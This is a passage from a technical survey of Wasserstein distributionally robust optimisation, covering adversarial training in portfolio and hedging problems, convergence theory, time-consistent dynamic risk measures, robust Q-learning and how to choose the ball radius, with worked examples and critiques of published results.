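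A limited adversary network can't make the portfolio reported at radius 1 optimal. A restricted adversary may raise the risk of some portfolios less than others, which would give the investor a reason to switch. But no adversary in the ball can add more than $7.5\varepsilon$ to any portfolio's risk, and at radius 1 the reported portfolio's risk already rises by that much. The portfolio from the smallest radius would therefore have had a worst-case risk at least 0.025 lower, however limited the network. The network's shape may still have misled the training.

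The stopping rule is a more serious suspect. The inner loop stops when the worst-case risk changes by less than 1 per cent. At radius 1 this risk is about 7.4, so the tolerance is 0.07, while the risks of the best portfolio and the equally weighted one differ by only 0.04. If the parameters of the decision start near zero, as is common, the search also starts near equal weights, and a run that stops early will stay there. (The printed algorithm has a stricter rule, 100 iterations without improvement, but a run of about 50 outer steps can't have used it.)

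The missing constraint term would also push the portfolio in the observed direction. With $\theta$ fixed, the outer gradient multiplies the effect of each outcome by the slope of $H_\theta$. Ordinary returns vary by only a few tenths, so the network must be extremely steep somewhere in the tail to lower the worst tenth by 10 on average. The decision then responds far too strongly to bad outcomes. The reported figures fit this explanation rather well. The portfolio that maximises the worst-tenth average and ignores the best tenth has tail averages of 0.084 and 0.34, and the one trained at radius 0.01 has 0.082 and 0.34. At radius 1, the reported averages are close to those of an investor who considers only the worst 2 or 3 per cent of outcomes.

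I can't tell from the published figures which of the last two explanations matters more. Restarting the run at radius 1 from the small-radius portfolio, and then restoring the constraint term, would show which. The inner loop is unnecessary for this experiment, because sorting a simulated sample gives the worst case directly. The adversary's network is more useful when the distribution must keep a structure under which the worst case has no closed form.

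### Hedging barrier options

Wu and Jaimungal apply the algorithm to a trader who has sold a barrier option. A knock-in call pays like an ordinary call, but only if the share price falls below a barrier at some point, while a knock-out call pays only if the price never does. The starting price and the strike are both 10, the barrier is 8.5, and the trader can adjust her hedge 50 times over the option's one-year life. Simulated prices follow the Heston model, in which volatility itself varies at random. The adversary's network distorts the final profit or loss within a Wasserstein ball with $p=1$ and a radius of 0.02.

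When the risk measure is ES on the worst fifth of outcomes, the robust trader holds more shares than the non-robust one if the option is far from paying, and fewer if it is well in the money. The difference is larger for a trader with weights of 7 on the worst tenth and 3 on the best. After a knock-out, when there is nothing left to hedge, the non-robust trader buys shares in the hope of a gain and the robust trader holds none.

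The closed form also casts doubt on these differences. An unrestricted adversary adds $5\times0.02=0.1$ to the ES of every strategy, and 0.14 to the gain-seeking trader's risk whatever her strategy, so the optimal hedge should not change in either case. This should hold for the trained adversary too, since Wu and Jaimungal argue that a network can approximate any continuous change in the distribution. The changes in strategy may therefore come from the training rather than the robust problem.

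Because a strategy can perform well whatever its origin, Wu and Jaimungal also tested the strategies under changed conditions. In the first test, volatility returns to its average more slowly than in training and has a weaker link to the share price. With transaction costs of 1 per cent, they set each option price so that ES would be 0.5 under the training model, then measured ES under the changed model.

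| Hedge | Knock-in price | Knock-in ES | Knock-out price | Knock-out ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 0.323 | 0.680 | 1.168 | 0.512 |
| Black–Scholes | 0.314 | 0.750 | 1.114 | 0.610 |

The robust network has a lower ES than the Black–Scholes hedge for both options, but its price is also higher. Each extra unit of price lowers ES by one unit, so the hedge itself accounts for 0.061 of the improvement for the knock-in call and 0.043 for the knock-out call. The Black–Scholes hedge is also a weak benchmark, since it ignores transaction costs and isn't designed to minimise ES. A non-robust network might also have beaten it.

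The second test does compare the two networks. For the gain-seeking trader, Wu and Jaimungal raise transaction costs from 1 to 7 per cent after training. The robust strategy gives up some of the largest gains, loses less in bad outcomes and has the lower risk. This is better evidence for the trained strategy, but it covers only one kind of change.

Wu and Jaimungal also found that the non-robust trader's behaviour changes abruptly with the weight she gives to gains. She hedges as long as losses get more than about 84 per cent of the weight for the knock-in call, or 81 per cent for the knock-out call. Below that she starts to speculate. With no option contract to hedge, doubling every position doubles the risk measure, so if any strategy has negative risk, the best one trades up to the position limit. Wu and Jaimungal report that robustness lowers the threshold, although with a constant penalty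 it shouldn't move.

### Moving whole price paths

When the adversary changes the price paths, the Wasserstein ball is on the inputs, and the penalty depends on how sensitive the hedge is to prices. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, train hedging networks against such an adversary. They write the risk measure as a minimum of expectations, as the threshold formula does for ES, and train the threshold along with the network.

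Let $g_n$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the prices on path $n$, and measure the distance between two paths by the largest price difference on any date. For a small radius, the adversary's best move is

$$\hat x_n=x_n+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_n)\left(\frac{\|g_n\|_1}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\frac1N\sum_n\|g_n\|_1^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

This attack is the simple shift with the sensitivity of each path in place of $\psi$. It moves every price on a path by the same amount, up or down, and moves more sensitive paths further. The paper proves that this attains the worst-case loss to first order as the radius shrinks. For larger radii, the attack takes several smaller steps and scales the total move back whenever it leaves the ball. The scaling factor should be $\min\{1,\varepsilon/\text{distance}\}$, but the paper prints a maximum, which would never shrink an attack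 that is too large.

In the Heston model, an attack on prices alone raised the loss of an ordinary hedging network from 1.93 to 2.45 at a radius of 0.1 and to 4.58 at 0.3. Training against attacks on both prices and variance helped most when data were scarce. With 5,000 training paths, the average loss on a million new paths was 2.86, compared with 6.21 for ordinary training. With 100,000 training paths, both methods had an average loss of about 1.95. The test paths came from the same process as the training paths, so most of the gain at 5,000 paths came from reduced overfitting.

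The evidence from real prices is more limited. He and colleagues trained on simulations fitted to five large US stocks before March 2020 and tested on the prices that followed. Adversarial training gave a better result for all five stocks when the simulations used fixed parameters, but for only three when the parameters varied at random. Each result comes from a single price path.

Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, let the adversary change both the paths and their probabilities. They simulate a market whose drift and volatility change over time, train on the early periods and test on the last. ES in the test period was 8.99 with ordinary training, 7.81 when the adversary could change only the paths, and 7.27 when it could change both. Giving recent paths more weight in the reference distribution lowered ES from 7.27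 to 7.22.

Their theorem also covers only small budgets, since it shows that the attack reaches the worst case to first order as both budgets go to zero. The budgets that performed best in validation weren't small. In the run with an ES of 7.22, the reweighting budget was large enough to discard half the paths and double the probability of the rest. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the lower ES, which was found by experiment. In a second experiment, with models fitted to stock prices, the combined adversary beat ordinary training in six of ten comparisons and tied in three.

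In these hedging problems the reference paths don't depend on the decision, so the constraint term that caused problems for the output ball doesn't arise. Holding the attacked paths fixed during the outer step therefore gives the right gradient, provided the attack is close to the worst case.

### Moving samples along Wasserstein gradients

The adversary can do without a network and treat each observation as a particle that she moves directly. For an expected loss $f$ and $p=2$, the particle that started at $x_i$ follows

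$$z_i\leftarrow z_i+\eta\,\big[\nabla f(z_i)-2\lambda(z_i-x_i)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first term is the Wasserstein gradient of the expected loss, and the second pulls the particle back towards its start. When the two balance, the particle satisfies the first-order condition for a worst-case distribution. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* makes the same connection for transport maps, which assign a destination to every starting point (*Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) treats the map itself as the variable).

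For a distortion risk measure, the first term is multiplied by $\psi$ at the particle's current rank. In the five-loss example with ES at level 0.6 and $\lambda=1.58$, a step size of 0.158 makes each step halve the remaining gap to the exact shift of 0.79. The two largest losses have risen by a total of 0.40 after one step, 0.59 after two and 0.69 after three.

The program also has to find $\lambda$. *Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge* (2026) moves a batch of particles until they settle, then raises $\lambda$ if they have moved farther on average than the ball allows and lowers it if they have moved less.

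Particles can get stuck where the gradient is zero. Suppose the insurer with three observations and a deductible of 1 now faces a radius of 1. In the exact worst case, the claims of 2, 1.5 and 0.7 all rise by 1, and the mean payment is 1.40. But a small increase in the claim of 0.7 leaves its payment at zero, so gradient steps never move that particle. The whole budget goes to the other two claims, and the mean payment reaches only 1.32.

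Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add random noise to each step, which lets particles leave such flat regions. The noise corresponds to an entropy term in the transport cost, so the method solves a slightly different problem that favours spread-out distributions. Without noise, it reduces to an algorithm that Sinha and colleagues published in 2017. Another version copies particles in regions that are bad for the decision maker and deletes others, so mass can jump between regions instead of moving there gradually.

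Xu and Zhu tested these methods on an image classifier for the CIFAR-10 dataset. The table gives the percentage of test images that the classifier got wrong, with and without an attack that slightly alters each image.

| Training | No attack | Strongest Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.4 | 78.3 |
| Particles without noise | 6.3 | 71.2 |
| Particles with noise | 12.1 | 27.7 |
| With noise, copying and deletion | 11.1 | 26.7 |

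Noise made far more difference than copying and deletion did. It also nearly doubled the error on unaltered images, which is a serious drawback if attacks are rare.

### What the convergence theorems cover

When both players take gradient steps, each changes the other's problem, and the process can circle or settle at a poor solution. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studies expected losses with a penalty on the squared Wasserstein distance. The decision and the particles move at the same time, with a smaller step for the decision. The paper proves that within a number of steps proportional to $1/\delta^2$, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the decision has norm at most $\delta$ at least once.

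The loss need not be convex in the decision, but the theorem places a strong condition on the adversary's problem. If $h$ is the loss at a particle's position minus the transport penalty, and $h^*$ is its maximum, then for some $m>0$

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla h\|^2\ge m\,(h^*-h)$$

at every position. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and it says that the gradient can vanish only at the maximum. The insurer's claim of 0.7 violates it at a radius of 1, since its gradient is zero and a better position exists. A strong enough penalty guarantees the condition for smooth losses, but it also keeps the particles near their starting points.

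The proof assumes that the reference distribution is known, and it covers neither sampling error nor the network that Cheng and colleagues train to imitate the particles so that the adversary can move new observations. In their small regression example with 200 observations, simultaneous steps needed 751 gradient evaluations to reach the same solution as a method that solved the adversary's problem at every step, which needed 1,078. On images, the gradients also shrank steadily, even with random batches and momentum, which the theorem doesn't cover.

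Xu and Zhu bound the total work for their noisy particles by a constant times $d/\delta^6$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the dimension. They replace the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with a log-Sobolev inequality, which guarantees that the particles approach their target distribution exponentially fast. The exponential rate can be very slow in high dimensions, so the work may be finite but still too much to carry out in practice.

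In *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Li and Jin (2026) also use a network for the adversary, but theirs generates whole outcomes, such as demand or the paths of pedestrians. A penalty based on a smoothed Wasserstein distance keeps the generated sample near the model's, and it is subtracted from the objective, as a maximising adversary requires. They give convergence results for the adversary's steps and, if the loss is convex in the decision, for both players together, but they say that the algorithm generally targets an approximately stationary solution, not a certified global maximum. In their navigation experiment, the method halved collisions relative to decisions that trusted the model.

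If the adversary stops short of the maximum, a decision looks safer than it is. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (2026), the decision maker responds to a nearly worst-case distribution at each step, and the bound on how far her average decision is from optimal includes a term for the adversary's shortfall.

If the loss is neither convex in the decision nor concave in the distribution, the guarantees are only local. Dixit, Upadrashta and Cloninger (2026), in *Riemannian ascent–descent for nonconvex nonconcave minimax landscapes*, write that no gradient method is known to converge globally for the general problem. They restrict the adversary to normal distributions and replace the ball with a penalty. If training starts close enough to a suitable set of local minima, it converges to a point where the adversary can't gain by a small move and the decision maker can't gain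 within the surrounding basin, though there may be a better solution in another basin.

None of these theorems applies to the algorithm of Jaimungal and colleagues, which uses a rank-dependent risk measure and a Wasserstein ball that moves with the decision. Their paper leaves its convergence as an open question.

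## Decisions taken over several periods

Jaimungal and colleagues trained traders that act many times, but the risk measure depends only on the final profit or loss. With such a criterion, a plan that is optimal at the start can stop being optimal when the trader re-evaluates it halfway through.

### Plans that need precommitment

Suppose a project runs into trouble next month with probability one half. If it doesn't, the decision maker loses nothing. If it does, she can carry on and lose 4 or 10 with equal probability, or pay a contractor 8 to take over. She minimises ES at level 0.5, the average of the worst half of outcomes.

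| Plan if there is trouble | ES today | ES next month, once there is trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 7 | 10 |
| Pay the contractor | 8 | 8 |

Today, the worst half of outcomes is the half with trouble, so ES averages the losses of 4 and 10, and she plans to carry on. If there is trouble next month, the worst half of the remaining outcomes is the loss of 10 alone, so she pays the contractor, although her plan already allowed for everything she has learned. An output ball of radius 0.5 around the final loss, with $p=2$, adds 0.71 to every number in the table, so she still reverses her decision.

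A plan like this is called a precommitment strategy because she can carry it out only if she binds herself in advance. If she can't bind herself, an ES of 7 isn't really available to her.

Time consistency rules out such reversals. Suppose two sequences of costs are identical until some later date, and from that date the first is no riskier than the second, whatever has happened by then. Coache and Jaimungal call a risk measure time-consistent if the first sequence is then also no riskier today. ES of the final loss is not time-consistent, because paying the contractor is at least as good in both states when judged next month, but worse when judged today.

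### Applying one-step balls backwards

The usual remedy is to measure risk one period at a time, working backwards from the last period. Coache and Jaimungal (2022) did this without a Wasserstein ball in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*. Their later method puts a Wasserstein ball around the conditional distribution at each step.

Let $s$ be the current state, $a$ the action and $S'$ the random next state. Write $G_{t,s,a}$ for the conditional distribution of the cost-to-go, $c(s,a,S')+V_{t+1}(S')$, which is this period's cost plus the risk of everything after it. With $V$ equal to zero after the last period, the recursion is

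$$V_t(s)=\min_a\ \sup_{F:\,W_2(F,\,G_{t,s,a})\le\varepsilon_s}\rho(F).$$

The adversary therefore distorts a distribution that already includes her own later distortions.

In the example, with a radius of 0.5 at both dates, the robust risk next month if there is trouble is 10.71 for carrying on and 8.71 for the contractor, so the decision maker knows today that she will then pay the contractor. If there is no trouble, the ball around a sure loss of 0 gives a risk of 0.71. Today's cost-to-go is therefore either 0.71 or 8.71. Its ES is 8.71, and today's ball raises the risk to 9.41. Without the balls, the recursion gives 8, compared with 7 if she could bind herself in advance.

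### When the radius changes the policy

If the weight $\psi$ never decreases, each one-step ball adds $\varepsilon_s\|\psi\|_2$. With a constant radius, every policy gets the same penalty in every period, so the robust and ordinary policies are the same. They are also the same if the radius depends only on the date, for example if it shrinks because the agent trusts her model more as the end approaches, a possibility Coache and Jaimungal suggest.

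A radius that varies between states can change decisions. It adds more to the risk of states where the model is less reliable. The added amount is the same for every action taken in a given state, so it affects only earlier decisions that lead to or away from that state. Suppose a trader can enter a familiar market with an ES of 3 and a radius of 0.1, or a new one with an ES of 2.8 and a radius of 0.5. At level 0.5 the two markets' robust risks are 3.14 and 3.51, so she enters the familiar market, although the new one has the lower ES under the model.

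Coache and Jaimungal instead keep the radius constant and require the adversary to preserve the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost-to-go. The worst-case quantile function is then

$$(F^*)^{-1}(u)=\mu+\frac{\lambda\,(G^{-1}(u)-\mu)+\psi(u)-1}{b},$$

where $b$ restores the variance and $\lambda$ falls as the radius grows. Once $\lambda$ reaches zero, the shape of the reference distribution no longer matters and the risk is $\mu+\sigma\|\psi-1\|_2$. For the five losses of the running example, no radius can raise ES at level 0.6 above 3.47.

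The constrained ball does not keep the risk measure monotone, although Coache and Jaimungal state that it does and the time-consistency argument needs it to. Suppose that next month a decision maker will be offered a gain of 1 with probability 0.1, and nothing otherwise. If she plans to accept, her loss has mean $-0.1$ and standard deviation 0.3. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary can replace it with an equal chance of gaining 0.4 or losing 0.2, so robust ES at level 0.5 is 0.2. If she plans to refuse, her loss is a sure 0, which the adversary can't change. She therefore prefers today to plan on refusing the gain, even though she would accept it if it were offered next month.

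The recursion still produces a policy that the decision maker will be willing to carry out, since each action is best given the later ones. But another policy may have a lower risk as measured today, and to follow that one she would again have to commit to it in advance.

### Learning the recursion from simulations

Solving the recursion exactly would require a conditional distribution for every state and action. Coache and Jaimungal instead approximate the solution with four neural networks. One is the policy (the "actor"), which maps a state to a single action. The other three (the "critic") estimate the distribution function of the cost-to-go, its mean, and the Q-function $Q(s,a)$, the robust risk of taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards.

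To fit the distribution function, they minimise the average of the score

$$\int\big(\widehat F(y\mid s,a)-\mathbf 1\{z\le y\}\big)^2dy$$

over simulated costs-to-go $z$. The true conditional distribution function has the lowest expected score, so the network can learn it from one simulated outcome per state. Non-negative weights in part of the network keep the estimate non-decreasing in $y$.

Each iteration then goes as follows.

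1. Simulate paths under the current policy, with some random actions for exploration. Compute each cost-to-go as the cost plus the current estimate of $Q$ at the next state.
2. Update the distribution function and the mean.
3. Use the distribution function to find the rank $u$ of each cost-to-go, and replace the cost-to-go by its worst-case value from the closed form.
4. Fit $Q$ to these worst-case values. For ES this requires a score for VaR and ES together, because no score is minimised by ES alone.
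5. Simulate again without the random actions and take one gradient step in the policy.

Slowly updated copies of the networks supply the targets, which keeps the estimates stable. If the weight decreases anywhere and the ball has no moment constraints, step 3 would need an isotonic projection and a search for $\lambda$ at every state and action, which Coache and Jaimungal consider computationally demanding.

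The policy step also needs correcting. By the envelope theorem, the derivative of the worst-case risk with respect to the action is

$$\frac{\lambda}{b}\int_0^1\psi\,\partial_aG^{-1}\,du+\frac{b-\lambda}{b}\int_0^1\big[(b-\lambda)(G^{-1}-\mu)+1\big]\,\partial_aG^{-1}\,du.$$

The printed gradient keeps the second term but replaces the first with the derivative of $Q$. Since $Q$ is the worst-case risk, its derivative already contains both terms, so the formula includes the second one twice. In the last period, the chain rule gives no extra term. If an action raises all five losses one for one, the correct derivative is 1, but the printed formula gives 1.72. The extra term vanishes as the radius shrinks, and at a very large radius it only doubles the step. At intermediate radii, it gives the mean and variance too much influence on the policy.

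The experiment is a portfolio problem with eight stocks and 12 trading dates over six months. The investor can't sell short and minimises dynamic ES at level 0.1 or 0.2. This averages the worst 90 or 80 per cent of outcomes in each period, so her risk aversion is mild. Prices come from a model with long-run relationships between the stocks, fitted to daily data up to the end of 2021. In the simulations, the standard deviation of returns per period ranges from 7 to 21 per cent.

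Without robustness, the investor holds a mix of high-return and low-volatility stocks. As the radius of the Wasserstein ball grows, her portfolio moves towards equal weights and her profits fall. At level 0.2 she prefers the less volatile stocks. Training took 500,000 iterations, or about 24 hours. Ten iterations took 2.0 seconds with 12 dates and 4.5 seconds with 48, and halving the number of stocks made little difference to the running time.

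The move towards equal weights is hard to attribute to the adversary. For a normal cost-to-go, ES at level 0.1 is the mean plus 0.20 standard deviations, and the constrained ball can raise that coefficient to at most 0.33. A stronger aversion to standard deviation would normally favour the less volatile stocks, not an even split. Slow training from a start near equal weights is another possible explanation, as in the allocation experiment of Jaimungal and colleagues. Coache and Jaimungal report results only for the simulated market they trained on, so the experiment does not test whether the robust policies do better when the model is wrong.

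### A ball around the transition probabilities

Most work on robust sequential decisions puts the ball around the distribution of the next state instead of the cost-to-go. The standard setting is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Neufeld and Sester, in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, take a finite set of states and maximise the expected discounted reward under the worst transition probabilities in the ball. Restated for losses, with reference probabilities $\widehat P_{s,a}$ and discount factor $\beta<1$, their recursion is

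$$V(s)=\min_a\ \max_{P:\,W_p(P,\,\widehat P_{s,a})\le\varepsilon}E_P\big[c(s,a,S')+\beta V(S')\big].$$

This is an input ball at each step, so even a constant radius can change the policy. In the project example, the contractor's price would stay at 8. The approach requires a meaningful distance between states, whereas Coache and Jaimungal's requires only simulated costs.

Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$ from one observed transition at a time. The robust version uses the dual of the worst-case expectation. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$, it updates

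$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[\lambda\varepsilon^p+\max_y\big\{c(s,a,y)+\beta\min_{a'}Q(y,a')-\lambda\|y-s'\|^p\big\}-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ solves the one-dimensional dual problem under the reference probabilities. Neufeld and Sester prove that $Q$ converges to the exact robust values if the process keeps visiting every state and action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

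They also bound the cost of robustness. If the true probabilities lie in the ball, the robust value exceeds the true optimum by at most a double sum that simplifies to

$$\frac{2(1+\beta)\,L\,\varepsilon}{(1-\beta)(1-\beta K)},$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the cost, $K$ measures how strongly the true transitions depend on the state and action, and $\beta K<1$. With $K=0$ and the discount factor of 0.45 in their experiments, the bound is $5.3L\varepsilon$. At a discount factor of 0.99 it is $398L\varepsilon$, which is too large to be of much use.

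In the first experiment, a player sees how many of ten coins show heads and bets on whether the next throw will show more or fewer. She wins or loses 1, a tie counts as a loss, and she may sit out. The reference model is ten fair coins. Under the ordinary policy, she bets unless exactly five coins show heads. Under the robust policy with $p=1$, she bets only after 0–2 or 8–10 heads when the radius is 0.5, only after 0, 1, 9 or 10 heads when it is 1, and never when it is 2. The table gives the total profit over 100,000 rounds when the coins have a different probability of heads.

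| Policy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −31,386 | −18,438 | −1,567 | 22,892 | 35,082 |
| Radius 0.5 | −24,728 | 4,554 | 16,491 | 13,323 | 9,920 |
| Radius 1 | −8,174 | 15,201 | 11,091 | 4,387 | 2,050 |
| Radius 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Robustness helps when the model is badly wrong, but the radius is a poor guide to how wrong the model must be. Ten coins that each have probability 0.4 of heads are at distance 1 from the reference, so the ball of radius 1 contains them, but the ordinary policy earns five times as much on them as the policy trained for that radius. The ball also contains much stranger distributions than biased coins. At a radius of 2, the player won't bet that ten coins will show more than zero heads, because the adversary can give ten tails a probability of 0.52.

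In a second experiment, the policies predicted whether Apple's next daily return would be strongly negative, slightly negative, slightly positive or strongly positive. The robust policy was right 27 times out of 94 (28.7 per cent) and the ordinary one 22 times (23.4 per cent). Random guessing would be right about 23 or 24 times, so the difference between the policies could easily be due to chance.

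For larger problems, Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) derive policy gradients for the same kind of ball in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*. If only one transition law is worst, the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with that law held fixed, as in Danskin's theorem. With finitely many states, a backward recursion gives the exact slope in each direction even if several laws are worst. In tests, the method closely recovered the policies from exact dynamic programming. The paper considers only expected returns, unlike the work of Coache and Jaimungal.

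### An adversary who chooses afresh

All these recursions assume rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice in one state or period does not limit her choice in another. This lets us find the worst case one step at a time, but it also lets her make inconsistent choices. In the coin game, she can make heads rare after a throw with few heads and common after a throw with many. This defeats the player's bets in both cases, which no fixed bias could do. She can also make a new choice each period, however much data the player has seen, so the policy gains nothing from learning about the coins during the game.

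Limiting the adversary jointly across states makes the problem much harder. Neufeld and Sester note that without rectangularity it can be provably intractable. One compromise limits the average distance over states and actions, though the adversary can still concentrate most of the allowed change in a few critical states. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a 2019 method by Abdullah and colleagues as an example. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also covers "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how often the probabilities may depart from the model.

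With a one-step ball of constant radius $\varepsilon$ in each period and a non-decreasing weight $\psi$, $T$ periods add $T\varepsilon\|\psi\|_q$ to the risk. This is reasonable if the model has a persistent bias, since an error of $\varepsilon$ in every period shifts the total by $T\varepsilon$, but it is too severe if errors in different periods tend to cancel.

Moresco, Mailhot and Pesenti (2023), in *Uncertainty Propagation and Dynamic Robust Risk Measures*, show that a further complication arises because a sure loss of zero can have positive risk. A KL set around a sure loss contains only that loss, but a Wasserstein ball of constant radius also contains higher losses. In the project example, suppose the decision maker replaces next month's uncertain loss with a sure charge equal to its risk, due before next month's ball applies. Her risk today should stay the same, but that ball adds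 a further 0.71 to the charge. Wasserstein balls therefore satisfy only a weaker property, weak recursiveness, under which the two risks agree after she subtracts the risk of zero from the charge. Moresco and colleagues prove that a dynamic robust risk measure has this property if and only if one-step sets can generate it backwards through time.

Their construction subtracts the risk of zero at every step except the outermost. With a constant radius, this leaves a single penalty no matter how long the horizon is, and the risk in the example is 8.71 instead of 9.41. Subtracting the last penalty as well would remove all robustness. (Their printed sum for norm balls subtracts one penalty too many, and it sets the one-step penalty to $\varepsilon$, which for ES is correct only at $p=\infty$.) Coache and Jaimungal subtract nothing, because the risk of zero doesn't depend on the policy.

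Even without a ball, applying ES in every period is much more cautious than applying it once. For 12 independent normal losses with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, ES of the total at level 0.95 is $7.1\sigma$, while applying ES recursively in each period gives $24.8\sigma$. A decision maker who switches to a dynamic measure at the same level therefore becomes far more risk-averse, even before she allows for distrust of the model.

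## How large the ball should be and what shape

The examples so far took the radius as given, but in practice a decision maker has to choose it, and the right size depends on the guarantee she wants. The radius needed to contain the true distribution can be a thousand times the radius that gives the best decision.

### A ball that contains the true distribution

Let the reference $\hat P_N$ be the empirical distribution of $N$ independent observations of $d$ risk factors, and suppose an input ball around it contains the true distribution $P$. Then, for any risk measure, the true risk of every decision is at most its worst-case risk over the ball. Because this bound holds for all decisions at once, including the one the decision-maker picks after seeing the data, it protects her fully against the optimizer's curse.

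To find a radius with this property, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use an inequality from *On the Rate of Convergence in Wasserstein Distance of the Empirical Measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2015). If the factors have light enough tails and $d\ne2$, then for $\varepsilon\le1$

$$P\big(W_1(\hat P_N,P)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le c_1\exp\big(-c_2N\varepsilon^{\max\{d,2\}}\big).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\eta$ and solving for the radius gives

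$$\varepsilon_N=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max\{d,2\}},$$

and a ball of this radius contains $P$ with probability at least $1-\eta$.

With $d > 2$ factors, the radius shrinks only at the rate $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of observations. A transport plan has to move all the mass of a continuous distribution to the $N$ sample points. In a unit cube, balls of radius $r$ around these points cover a volume proportional to $Nr^d$, so most of the mass lies at a distance of order $N^{-1/d}$ from the nearest observation. Halving the Wasserstein radius takes $2^d$ times as many observations, or 1,024 times as many with ten factors. The constants also depend on the unknown distribution, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose the radius from the data instead in their experiments.

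### Radii for narrower guarantees

The worst-case risk of a decision bounds its true risk whenever it is at least as high, even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. At $p=1$, the worst-case mean of a convex loss with Lipschitz constant $K$ is the sample mean plus $\varepsilon K$. The standard error of the sample mean is at most $Ks/\sqrt N$, where $s^2$ is the sum of the factors' variances. For any single decision fixed in advance, a radius of $1.64\,s/\sqrt N$ therefore gives a valid bound about 95 per cent of the time in large samples. The number of factors affects $s$ but not the $1/\sqrt N$ rate.

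When a decision is chosen from the data, the bound must hold for many decisions at once. Rui Gao (2022), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves such bounds with a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$, plus terms that depend on how rich the set of decisions is. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2019), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, reach the same rate by requiring only that the ball contain some distribution for which the decision that is optimal under the true distribution is also optimal. For general risk measures and losses that depend on a weighted sum of the factors, *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) also avoids the $N^{-1/d}$ rate. The projection identity for portfolios makes this plausible, since only the one-dimensional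 distributions of the portfolio losses matter.

The gap between these requirements can be enormous. Suppose an investor takes positions $a$ in 100 assets with independent normal returns, each with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. She doesn't know the means. Trading costs are quadratic, so her loss is $\tfrac12\|a\|^2-a\cdot X$. If she trusts the sample, her best position is the vector $\bar x$ of average returns. With the Euclidean distance, the ball adds $\varepsilon\|a\|$ to her expected loss, and the robust position is $\bar x$ shortened by $\varepsilon$. Write $m$ for the true mean vector and

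$$Q=\frac{\bar x\cdot(\bar x-m)}{\|\bar x\|}$$

for the amount by which the sample overstates her return per unit of position.

The worst case is at least as high as her true expected loss exactly when $\varepsilon\ge Q$, so a bound that holds 95 per cent of the time needs the 95 per cent quantile of $Q$. Her expected loss exceeds the lowest possible one by

$$\tfrac12E\big[\|\bar x-m\|^2-2\varepsilon Q+\varepsilon^2\big],$$

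which is smallest at $\varepsilon=E[Q]$.

| What the radius has to achieve | $N=100$ | $N=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| The ball contains the true distribution | at least 12 | at least 11 |
| The worst case bounds the true expected loss, 95 per cent of the time | 0.84 | 0.026 |
| The decision has the lowest true expected loss on average | 0.70 | 0.010 |

The top row gives the typical distance from a new observation to the nearest one in the sample, which is a lower bound on how far any transport plan must move the mass. This distance barely shrinks with a hundred times as much data.

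To choose the radius by cross-validation, the decision maker holds back part of the data, optimises on the rest at several radii, and keeps the radius whose decision has the lowest risk on the held-out data. In their portfolio experiment, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found that the true risk of the robust decision first fell and then rose as the radius grew, so an intermediate radius was best. However, cross-validation gives no bound on the risk, and it is noisy when the risk depends on a few extreme observations.

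Resampling can instead be used to choose a radius at which the worst-case risk is meant to be an upper bound on out-of-sample risk. Liu, Zhang and Zuo (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under symmetry, unimodality, and Wasserstein constraints*, do this for ES at level 0.975. They draw 500 bootstrap samples from the data and compare the worst-case ES around each sample with the ES of the observations left out of it. They choose the smallest radius at which the worst-case ES is at least as high as the left-out ES in 95 per cent of the samples. For normal data with known mean and variance, the median radius falls from 0.18 at 250 observations to 0.065 at 2,000, close to the $N^{-1/2}$ rate.

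The 95 per cent applies to the left-out observations and is not a guarantee about the true ES. With 1,000 normal observations, the error was on the safe side, as the worst case exceeded the true ES in all 1,000 simulated datasets. The left-out observations make up only about 37 per cent of the data, so their ES is noisier than that of the full sample, which probably makes the radius larger than necessary. With 250 observations in total, only about two of the left-out ones fall in the tail that ES averages.

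Expert judgement can set the radius without a large sample. The decision maker lists the rival models she finds plausible and takes the smallest ball around the reference model that contains them. Liu, Vanduffel and Bernard do this for an insurance portfolio of 100 dependent risks, with a reference model and seven alternatives that all have mean 11.1 and standard deviation 4.1. Their radius is 1.19, the distance from the reference to the furthest alternative, a Weibull distribution. The worst-case risk is then an upper bound on the true risk if the true distribution lies in the ball, but nobody can say how probable that is. A single model on the list can also determine the radius.

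### The large-sample objection

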